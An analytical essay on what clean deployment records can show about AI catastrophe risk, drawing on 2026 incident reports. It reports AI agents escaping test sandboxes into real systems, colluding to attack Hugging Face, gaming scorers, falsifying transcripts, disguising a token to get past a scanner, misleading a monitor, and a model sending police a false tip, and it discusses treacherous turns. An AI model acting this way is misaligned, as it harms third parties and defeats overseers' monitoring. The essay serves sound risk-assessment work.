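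A few failures can leave an assessor more confident than no failures would. An isolated failure followed by a success shows that the software can go from failing to succeeding, which is evidence against the worst case. For an AI developer, a log with some small, isolated mistakes is at least evidence that the log records mistakes.

### Incidents without a denominator

Public databases collect reports of harm from AI but lack matching data on exposure. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that reports can increase because the systems have become more dangerous, more people use them, or journalists have become more interested. They propose adjusting the counts for delays, exposure and media attention, as public health officials do with disease cases, and then having experts judge whether a type of harm is rare, spreading or established.

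The researchers could check how informative the reports are for self-driving cars, because California requires companies testing them in the state to report both collisions and miles. Monthly incident counts in the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, had a correlation of only 0.12 with the official collision counts. When the researchers used each source to classify every month by the state of the risk, the two classifications matched in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. The number of incidents in the database stayed flat while miles driven grew, so the rate per mile seemed to be falling, but that trend was not statistically significant.

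They had no such figures for deepfakes, the fake images, audio and video that AI tools produce. They counted the stars that eight deepfake programs had received on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. After this adjustment, the risk appeared to jump in March 2022, a year before the number of incidents rose sharply. Stars are easy to count but fail the other tests. They measure interest in a program, and one person who never gives a star can produce thousands of fakes.

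The number of incidents is also uncertain. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the OECD's incident monitor processes news in four-day windows. Articles about one event may appear months apart, so the monitor can record it as several incidents. The AI Incident Database undercounts when it puts closely related events under a single title.

Developers could supply much better denominators than outsiders can, but they mostly publish numbers that interest investors and customers. OpenAI, for example, gave its token count in an announcement that it had raised $122 billion. No major developer seems to publish regular totals of tool actions, agent-hours, tasks by length or attempted misuse for each model, and counts of opportunities for failure are even harder to find.

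Anthropic's study suggests that a developer could fill part of this gap by classifying a random sample of actions, rather than every action, and applying the result to the total. If its agents took a billion actions in a month and 0.8% were irreversible, that would be 8 million irreversible actions. Anthropic has published the percentage but not the total.

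## The bounds that an AI deployment record supports

An analyst who wants to put an upper bound on the rate of AI catastrophes has to define a catastrophe before looking for one. Suppose a catastrophe is a single event that kills at least 100 people or causes at least $1 billion in damage, and that originates with a language model or an agent built on one. An event originates with a model if the model's own actions caused the harm and nobody asked for it. This definition excludes an attack that a person plans with a chatbot's help, but includes a disaster that an agent causes while doing harmless work.

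No publicly known event meets this definition. The worst model-originated events that developers disclosed in 2026 were break-ins at real organisations during cybersecurity tests, which fall far short of it. The record therefore contains zero catastrophic events, and the bound depends on which denominator the analyst chooses.

### One clean year in several units

A year in which about a billion people use language models every week, slightly fewer than OpenAI alone reported in September 2026, contains 52 billion user-weeks. If no catastrophe occurred in that year, the rule of three puts the rate at no more than 6 × 10⁻¹¹ per user-week. If one model was in service throughout, the same year contains only twelve model-months, and the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/12), gives a bound of 22% per model-month. The approximation 3/*n* gives 25% because it is poor for so few trials. If ten different models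 have been in service without a catastrophe, the exact bound is 26% per model.

| Unit | Exposure without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| User-weeks | 52 billion | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| User-weeks with an agent | 1.8 billion | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Model-months | 12 | 22% |
| Distinct models | 10 | 26% |

If use is constant, the bound per user-week is equivalent to the bound per month, even though the number is billions of times smaller. A rate of 6 × 10⁻¹¹ per user-week, multiplied by a billion users and the number of weeks in a month, gives 0.25 expected catastrophes a month, or a 22% chance of at least one. Under either bound, the record does not rule out a rate that would cause an average of three catastrophes over another year of the same use.

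The two bounds diverge when use grows. If the number of users doubles, the bound per user-week allows six expected catastrophes next year, while the bound per month still allows three. The higher figure is appropriate if each user-week carries its own small risk, and the lower one if the danger comes from a trigger that reaches all copies at once. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for catastrophes, so a cautious analyst would use the higher figure.

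If only agents can cause a catastrophe, people who just chat contribute no exposure. The second row of the table is based on a year at 35 million weekly users, about the number who used OpenAI's work and coding products in September. If ten times as many people use agents next year but the total number of users stays the same, the bound for all users will still allow three catastrophes, but the bound for agent users will allow thirty.

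The 26% is an upper limit on how often developers put into service a model that goes on to cause a catastrophe. This limit depends on the number of models, not the number of users, and it would take 299 models to bring it down to 1%. Forecasts for the eleventh model are lower, at 1 in 12 under the formula for an observer who starts in ignorance and 4% under the Strathclyde formula.

A longer record lowers the bound only slowly. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so 48 months had passed by the end of November 2026. Even if all 48 counted equally, although the early models could do far less, the upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe would be 6% a month. That still allows a 53% chance of at least one in the next year. Showing that the chance is below 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

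### Events that nobody traces to a model

These bounds assume that somebody would have noticed any catastrophe and identified a model as its origin. If *d* is the chance of that, *n* units of exposure are worth only *dn*, and the bound becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(*dn*)

If people would notice only a tenth of events (*d* = 10%), the bound per user-week rises tenfold, to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The monthly bound from the twelve model-months rises from 22% to more than 200%, so those months place no limit on the monthly probability. Even if a catastrophe happened every month, there would be a 28% chance that nobody had traced any of the twelve to a model. A clean year supports a monthly bound below 100% only if *d* is more than 22%.

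People would certainly notice 100 deaths, but they might not find the cause. If an agent disabled a hospital network using a stolen password, investigators might blame a human hacker.

A minor incident in 2026 shows how long detection can take. Late on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder. It claimed to remember someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Anthropic had instructed it not to create accounts, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

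The notification went to the police's spam folder. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that nobody knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

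Anyone who counted such events in mid-September would have missed this one. If every event took 72 days to find, a year with no known events would provide only 293 days of evidence, and the bound would rise by about a quarter. It would rise further if use were growing, because the last 72 days would then contain the most exposure. The police did not find the event, although they had the tip in their records. Anthropic found it because it kept logs and searched them, which a developer may be unable to do when customers run agents on their own computers.

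### Break-ins during tests

Less serious events are common enough to count. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its past tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its models could have reached the internet and found three incidents, involving six runs.

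In each incident, a model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration it did, and it broke into a real organisation's systems. The most serious impact was on a company where four runs reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had noticed nothing.

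The search found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had known of none before the search. A clean record of the same length would have given an upper bound of one in 47,000, half the rate the search found.

The search also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic reported in September. It had happened in January and had taken about seven months to find. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The scan found the same four incidents, which occurred in seven runs, and no others as severe.

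The highest rate comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of AISI's 43 runs, the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The 95% interval for this rate is about 10% to 36%.

| Record | Runs | Runs with an event | Rate |
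|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test of one model | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first review | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts flagged in the wider scan | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider scan | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The last two rates describe the same seven runs. They differ because in most of the 481 million transcripts the model had little or no opportunity to reach a real system. AISI, by contrast, had deliberately enabled internet access, as was standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time. It also tested only one model and defined an event more broadly than Anthropic did. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had internet access and could not easily complete its task without going outside the test.

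METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Many were mistakenly given impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

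Counting agents gives a failure rate of a few per cent at most, but the agents recruited and helped each other, so their 700 failures were not independent. They count as one event when estimating how often such an experiment leads to an attack. With one event, the 95% upper limit on the expected number of attacks is 4.74 across as many experiments of this kind as OpenAI had run. METR does not report how many experiments that was.

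### Searches that can fail

Anthropic's wider scan found all four known incidents again, but a scan that catches only 47% of incidents would have a 5% chance of doing the same. The 95% lower bound on the scan's detection rate is therefore 47%, and a cautious analyst would roughly double any upper bound on the incident rate that relies on the scan. Even the 47% figure is optimistic, because the people who designed the scan already knew about the four incidents. A better check would be to plant realistic but harmless incidents among the transcripts and count how many the scan finds.

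Unlike a reactor protection system, an AI agent can falsify the log of its own operation. In the OpenAI incident, agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, although all the changes it saw were small. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught its incidents. One kind, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the case that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and 15 real systems installed it. The model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The formula 3/(*dn*) assumes that all events are equally easy to detect. If the reasoning that leads a model to do harm also misleads the monitor,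 the worst events may be the hardest to detect.

Anthropic's interpretation changed too. In July, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. Anyone counting alignment failures would have had to add several old incidents to the count.

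### From break-ins to catastrophes

An analyst can estimate the rate of catastrophes by multiplying the rate of these events by the chance that one becomes catastrophic, as engineers multiply the failure rates of two aircraft engines. The reports from 2026 describe six incidents: one at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and one at AISI. None became catastrophic. With six trials, the 95% upper bound on the chance of escalation is 39%, which is too high to be useful. Reducing it to 1% would require about 300 incidents, none of them catastrophic.

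The six incidents are also not typical of ordinary use. In Anthropic's and AISI's tests, the developers had switched off safeguards that normally protect the public models. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. A catastrophe could also happen in a different way, for example through an agent that controls a chemical plant, and a count of break-ins would be of little use in estimating that risk.

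The incidents are better evidence against particular safety arguments. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued to attack it, which counts against the argument that a model will stop once it knows its target is real. Anthropic's tests had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, so the incidents also count against relying on testing before release. One counterexample shows that a developer using such an argument needs another layer of protection, whatever the failure rate.

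Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the OpenAI attack is "a major warning shot" and might be the last. If similar incidents do stop, the reason might be that models have become safer, that test environments have become more secure, or that models have become better at avoiding detection. A falling count would not show which, just as a falling number of disengagements does not prove that a self-driving car has improved.

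### Forecasts from near misses

A record without failures is more informative if somebody measures how close each success came to failing. Jones and colleagues use such measurements when they extrapolate from the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow with the sample's size. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. For the kind of distribution the researchers assume,

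−ln *Q*(*n*) = *c* · *n*^(−*k*)

where *c* and *k* are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest test queries.

Suppose that the riskiest of 100 queries produces the harmful output once in 100 million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If the pattern continues, it halves again with every tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
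|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | About 1 in 3 |

A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no harmful output. By the rule of three, the tester would put the average failure probability at no more than 0.3%. The tester could not tell from this result that a million queries would probably include one that produces harmful output a third of the time.

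To test the method, Jones and colleagues used sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries about dangerous substances to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and for the versions of those models from before safety training. Overall, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of the true probabilities were so small that even errors this large made little practical difference.

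A simpler method fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries instead of a line to the ten highest, and it performed worse. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and 72% of its forecasts were too low, about twice the share for the main method. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they make a developer overconfident.

Another experiment comes closer to testing harm that originates with the model. The researchers had a model write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that companies use to make a chatbot act as, say, a medical assistant. With these prompts in place, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. In some test sets, no prompt made Claude prefer the bad answer. For these sets, forecasts of the highest probability Claude would give the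 bad answer in a larger set of prompts were wrong by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. As the researchers acknowledge, a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

The largest deployments in the experiments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test sets. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. A type of query that occurs once in a million queries would probably be absent from a test of 1,000, and a line fitted to the other queries would not reveal it.

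Rare failures are also harder to predict in long-running agents. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so repeating one of them 1,000 times would take at least 10,000 hours. The OpenAI attack developed over several days from messages between hundreds of agents, and no single query's elicitation probability could have predicted it.

Anthropic used a less resource-intensive version of the same idea when it restarted its models from points partway through the incidents. One of them, an internal research model, had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, which Anthropic found somewhat encouraging in July. In the repeated runs, the model usually continued the attack. A record of only the original run would have made a lucky outcome look like good behaviour.

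Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking elicitation probabilities during deployment, so that a developer can see the highest ones rising before a failure occurs. The developer would not need to invent test queries and could update the forecast as use changes.

### Test rates and field rates

A rate measured in a test is usually the chance of failure in a situation that the testers have chosen. The rate in real use, the field rate, also depends on how often such situations arise:

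field rate = frequency of the situation × chance of failure in that situation

Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. If a model with the 80% rate causes one incident in 23,500 runs, the situation must arise in about one run in 19,000, and a model with the 30% rate would cause an incident in about one run in 63,000. This assumes the models behave the same way outside the simulation. Anthropic is cautious about that because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

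A test rate also depends on which scenarios the testers include. Suppose they give two agents the same 25 scenarios, and one agent cheats in 1% of runs and the other in 60%. The difference is large enough to matter when choosing between them, but it does not show that the second agent cheats on most everyday tasks. More runs would make the rates for these scenarios more precise without adding new situations. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real work, a type of task missing from all 25 could make up as much as 11% of that work.

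*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports a rate from tests and a rate from monitoring. In coding tests where the testers supplied the beginning of the model's output, the model behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time. Automated monitoring found it circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs). The two rates measure different behaviour, so they do not show that the tests exaggerate the danger by a factor of 2,000.

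A rate per completion can also make frequent events look rare. An agent may produce hundreds of completions on one task. If each completion carries the same independent 0.01% risk of a circumvention, a task that takes 500 completions has about a 5% chance of including one. At that rate, a billion completions would contain about 100,000 circumventions.

### Events that leave no observers

Some catastrophes could never appear in a record because nobody would survive to keep it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call this gap the *Anthropic Shadow* ("anthropic" refers to human observers, not the AI company). They argue it makes people underestimate the risk of extinction.

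Suppose a disaster has probability *P* of happening in some period, and humanity survives it with probability *Q*. Among the histories that still contain observers afterwards, the share with a disaster in the past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this share is only 9%. Observers who took it for the probability of the disaster would underestimate that probability more than fivefold. If nobody can survive the disaster, every observer finds a clean record however dangerous the period was, so the record seems to contain no evidence.

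The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that the shadow does not create a bias like ordinary survivorship bias. Survival can still be evidence of lower risk. For example, someone might think it equally likely that AI has a 5% or a 0.1% chance of killing everyone in any given month. Humanity's chance of surviving 48 months is about 9% at the higher risk and 95% at the lower. By Bayes' theorem, surviving those 48 months raises the probability of the lower risk from 50% to 92%, as would any other clean record with these probabilities.

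Only survivors can make this calculation, but a clean record still counts as evidence because it was not certain that anyone would survive to make it. Most of the people now assessing AI were alive before ChatGPT went into service in November 2022 and could have died since. A defender of the anthropic shadow could object that survivors were certain to find a clean record. That objection has more force for asteroid impacts in the distant past, which could have prevented humans from ever evolving.

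The dispute does not affect most events above the threshold of 100 deaths, because billions of people would survive to record them. For extinction itself, accepting Thomas's argument restores only the ordinary bound, which after 48 months still allows a risk of up to 6% a month.

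## From the record of earlier models to the safety of more capable ones

A developer about to release a new model has no service history for it. All the clean years belong to earlier models, and anyone who wants to count them in the new model's favour has to argue roughly like this:

1. Earlier models caused no catastrophic event over a large exposure.
2. People would have noticed such an event.
3. The new model resembles the earlier ones in the respects that matter.
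4. People will use it in similar ways.
5. The risk of a catastrophic event from the new model is therefore low.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, makes a version of this argument. It assesses whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic had already deployed its previous models widely, including for fairly high-stakes work. If any of them had been coherently pursuing misaligned goals, the company writes, "we would likely expect to have seen warning signs indicating this". (A model pursues a goal coherently if it works towards the goal in many different situations and takes opportunities to hide it.) Anthropic saw no such signs and concludes that its training tends to produce models without such dangerous goals. It considers Opus 4.6 similar enough to its predecessor,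 Opus 4.5, to be very unlikely to have them.

Anthropic relies on the absence of warning signs as well as the absence of catastrophes. This strengthens its argument, because a model with a harmful goal should show warning signs far more often than it manages to kill 100 people. But the argument works only if such models are bad at hiding their goals. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training produces a model with such a goal. A record without warning signs reduces that chance to 0.6% if 95% of these models would show them, but only to 5% if half would.

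Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, states this condition explicitly. It argues that the earlier models could not reliably hide such goals over a large volume of use. Once a model can do so, its clean record is weaker evidence that its successors are safe.

Developers also miss things that nobody is hiding. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier (an automatic filter). Zvi Mowshowitz asks "So, are you sure you would notice?" in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointing out that Anthropic found the break-ins in its cybersecurity tests only after events at OpenAI prompted a search.

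### Does the new model resemble the old one?

Anthropic warns that its reasoning is "not a fully general form of argument" and cannot show in advance that all its future models will be safe. It depends on three conditions:

- The company has experience of deploying a model with similar training.
- That model is not dramatically less capable than the new one.
- It gave no significant early warning signs, although researchers inside and outside the company could see much of its use and actively looked for them.

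Within two months, Anthropic had a model, Mythos Preview, that met the condition on capability less clearly. It was further ahead of Opus 4.6 than earlier releases had been of their predecessors, so Anthropic gave "less overall weight to this continuity argument than we have previously". Anthropic still counted the record as some evidence, based on the aspects of development that matter most for alignment. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* calls the argument weak and notes that Anthropic admits this. The public version gives no figure for the reduced weight.

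Two equally capable models can also differ in alignment. Anthropic acknowledges that its defences don't definitively rule out someone poisoning the training data or sabotaging training in another way. It also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It did not think these errors posed significant risks at that level of capability, but it considered the standard of rigour too low for more capable models.

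A developer can guard against wishful comparisons between models by setting the conditions for comparison before the new model exists. Anthropic's (2025) pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 stated the conditions under which its analysis would also cover a later model. The report left out most evidence from Opus 4's deployment so that the analysis would apply more readily to successors. Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. An analysis that can exclude the company's own models is more credible than one written to fit a model ready for release.

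### Will people use it in similar ways?

The greater capability that makes people want a new model also leads them to give it harder work, more access and less supervision. Anthropic describes Opus 4.6 as highly capable at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. For Mythos Preview, it writes "hours or days" and adds that people use the model more autonomously than any earlier model.

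In the February report, Anthropic says it would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably complete complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed their work. It would consider such sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. The likelihood of sabotage would then also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. A record from closely supervised use is therefore weak evidence about the safety of unsupervised use, even for the same model.

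Developers can prevent some uses of a model. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to only a small group of outside customers and did not let it manage access controls within the company. But Anthropic acknowledges that the model had the opportunity to carry out most of the harmful actions the company analyzed, so these limits alone were not enough.

### Harms that earlier models could not cause

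If a harm requires an ability that earlier models lacked, their operation contains no exposure to it. Let *a* be the share of past uses in which the model could have caused the harm. The rule of three then becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(*an*)

where *p* is the bound for occasions on which the model is able to cause it. If *a* is zero, there is no bound at all. The record is then consistent with a new model that causes the harm every time it can.

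OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The test used a public benchmark in which people compete to train a small language model in the fewest steps. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to block outside access, and then posted its results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

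Earlier models had given up on posting when they met the same restriction. If they had met such barriers 10,000 times without ever getting out, the upper bound on their escape rate would have been 0.03%. That bound would have been correct for them, but it could not have been used to predict the behavior of a model persistent enough to spend an hour looking for a way out.

The objection is weaker if less capable models try to escape and fail. Even an attempt with no chance of success is a warning sign, and a developer can count such attempts. OpenAI's earlier models mostly left no such sign, because they stopped at the barrier. A developer can't easily tell whether a model stopped because it respected the restriction or because it couldn't think of anything else to try.

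### Conduct that depends on the stakes

Ordinary software faults don't depend on whether anyone is watching. The Patriot's clock would have drifted just as far under inspection. But a model might behave well because it expects people to catch it if it misbehaves, and behave differently once it expects to succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

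A misaligned model might decide that "it cannot afford to risk getting caught" and do nothing, or nothing anyone would notice for many months after release. Anthropic accepts that this is possible in principle. In that case, good behaviour even in high-stakes work would not be sufficient evidence of alignment. Anthropic distinguishes misalignment that appears across a broad range of situations from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Mowshowitz objects that the context could be the model's confidence that it is not being tested, or that it has "the leverage to gain a lot from doing this".

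Such a model has no constant failure rate to estimate. Suppose it would do serious harm on half of the occasions when it was sure of success, and never otherwise. If no such occasion has arisen in a billion conversations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three failures per billion, but the chance of harm on the first such occasion is 50%. Another billion ordinary conversations would halve the bound without changing that chance.

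The clean record can even help create the opportunity for misbehaviour. People usually extend a system's access because it has behaved well, and more access is what would make misbehaviour worthwhile for a model of this kind. This can happen without anyone intending it, even when a developer expands access in small, cautious steps.

Current models have so far looked more reckless than patient. In one of the 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation while it acted on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and still attacked. Its conduct depended less on whether it was in a test than its reasoning suggested. This is bad news about the model, but a system that misbehaves both in tests and outside them is easier to catch than one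 that misbehaves only outside them.

Anthropic mainly responds to the problem of a patient model by arguing that one is very unlikely to appear without warning. It expects to see "intermediate failures" first, from models that have begun to develop the tendency but cannot yet hide it well. This makes sense if abilities develop gradually, but is much less reassuring if a single release brings both the tendency and the skill to conceal it.

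### Releasing models in steps

OpenAI bases its approach to safety on the view that AI will develop gradually. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive as a sudden transformation, and initially held back its language model GPT-2 for that reason. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, where developers can make each system safe by learning from the one before. It calls this iterative deployment, and argues that on this view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

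The record of earlier models is the best reply to the missing-exposure objection. No earlier model has done exactly what the new one can do, but if capabilities and access grow in small steps, most of what the new model does will be familiar, and the unfamiliar part will be only slightly harder. Tendencies also persist, so a developer who sees a model work around minor restrictions to finish its tasks has reason to expect a stronger successor to try the same with major ones.

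The method worked in the episode with the long-running model. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed the failures, but staff noticed them because they were using the model on a limited scale and monitoring it. In another task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions, and a scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop it.

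The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks without a serious circumvention. Its post appeared on 20 July 2026, one day before it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The post concerns internal use, while the attack came from agents in a test environment, so the two are consistent. But the attack shows that a few weeks without a serious circumvention in one setting can reveal little about another.

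Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before using the model more widely within the company as an agent. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use, because the company could hardly test long, networked tasks in so short a time. The institute concludes that staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation should become more central than testing before release.

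Both cases support iterative deployment as a way to find failures, but they offer much less support for inferring safety from a stage without one. If 1,000 long sessions pass without an escape, the rule of three still allows an average of up to 3,000 escapes in a wider release with a million sessions. Iterative deployment also needs the first failure to be small enough to learn from, as an unauthorised GitHub post was. The steps between models need to be reasonably even too, but Mowshowitz considers the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as large as several ordinary releases.

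OpenAI calls insights from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive for future systems and training paradigms". But Miles Brundage, who used to lead its policy research, is worried about the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he argues that OpenAI's post subtly tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under that standard, a clean record would be enough to justify a release, even though it is not strong enough evidence to do so.

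Evidence of failure in earlier models applies to later ones more readily than evidence of safety does. One failure shows that a developer's methods can produce a certain tendency, and that conclusion doesn't require a matching amount of exposure. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and applied the new rating to its next models.

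### The European rule for reusing evidence

A European Union code of practice sets out conditions under which safety evidence for one model may be used for another. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as voluntary and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security.

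That chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets a developer classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The classification applies to one risk at a time, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. A reference model has to meet these conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has passed a full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
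- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on simple benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard a negligible margin of error, and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
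- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially higher, and has no other reason to think it is.

Where information is missing or measurements are uncertain, the developer has to include a sufficiently wide safety margin.

A developer whose model qualifies may skip independent outside evaluation for that risk and need not give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer no longer has to update its report every six months. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it does not have to publish summaries either. The developer must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and give the AI Office its justification for the comparison.

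In *The EU Code of Practice*, speakers at an event held by the research group FAR.AI explain the purpose. A developer that trains a large model and two smaller ones together can demonstrate that the large one is safe and, with similar safeguards, reuse the evidence for the others. Developers can therefore reuse evidence for an equally capable or weaker model, but not for a materially stronger one. This limit largely avoids the missing-exposure objection, so the Code does not support the transfer argument for more capable models, where developers most want to use it.

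Anthropic's policy also distinguishes models by capability, requiring a published discussion of how the earlier risk analysis changes when a model is "significantly more capable." In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concludes that this model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company gave partners access to Mythos Preview before publishing such a discussion.

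The Code's rule has weaknesses. A model can become a reference because it was on the market by July 2025, even if it has had little use and no full assessment under the Code. Equal benchmark scores are also better evidence of equal ability than of equal conduct. The Code lists a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated as a source of risk, and a developer may not know of a difference that appears only outside tests. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped, and people can keep using the exempted model during that time.

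### A floor under the total risk

The limits of an old record become clearer with numbers. Let *s* be the probability that the new model shares the old model's risk, *p* that old risk over a year, and *r* the new model's risk if it does not share the old one. The total risk for the year is

*sp* + (1 − *s*)*r*

A longer clean record can reduce only *p*. Even if *p* falls to zero, the total cannot fall below (1 − *s*)*r*. With *s* = 0.9 and *r* = 1%, this floor is 0.1%:

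| Old model's yearly risk (*p*) | New model's total yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% |
| 0.01% | 0.109% |
| 0 | 0.1% |

By the rule of three, reducing the bound on the old risk from 0.1% to 0.01% takes ten times as much exposure. That reduction lowers the total risk by less than half, and no amount of further exposure can lower it much further.

The floor depends heavily on *r*, which we can't estimate from the old record. If *r* is 10% rather than 1%, the floor is 1%. A high *r* is plausible in the cases that matter most, because the ability that distinguishes a new model from its predecessors may be the one a catastrophe requires.

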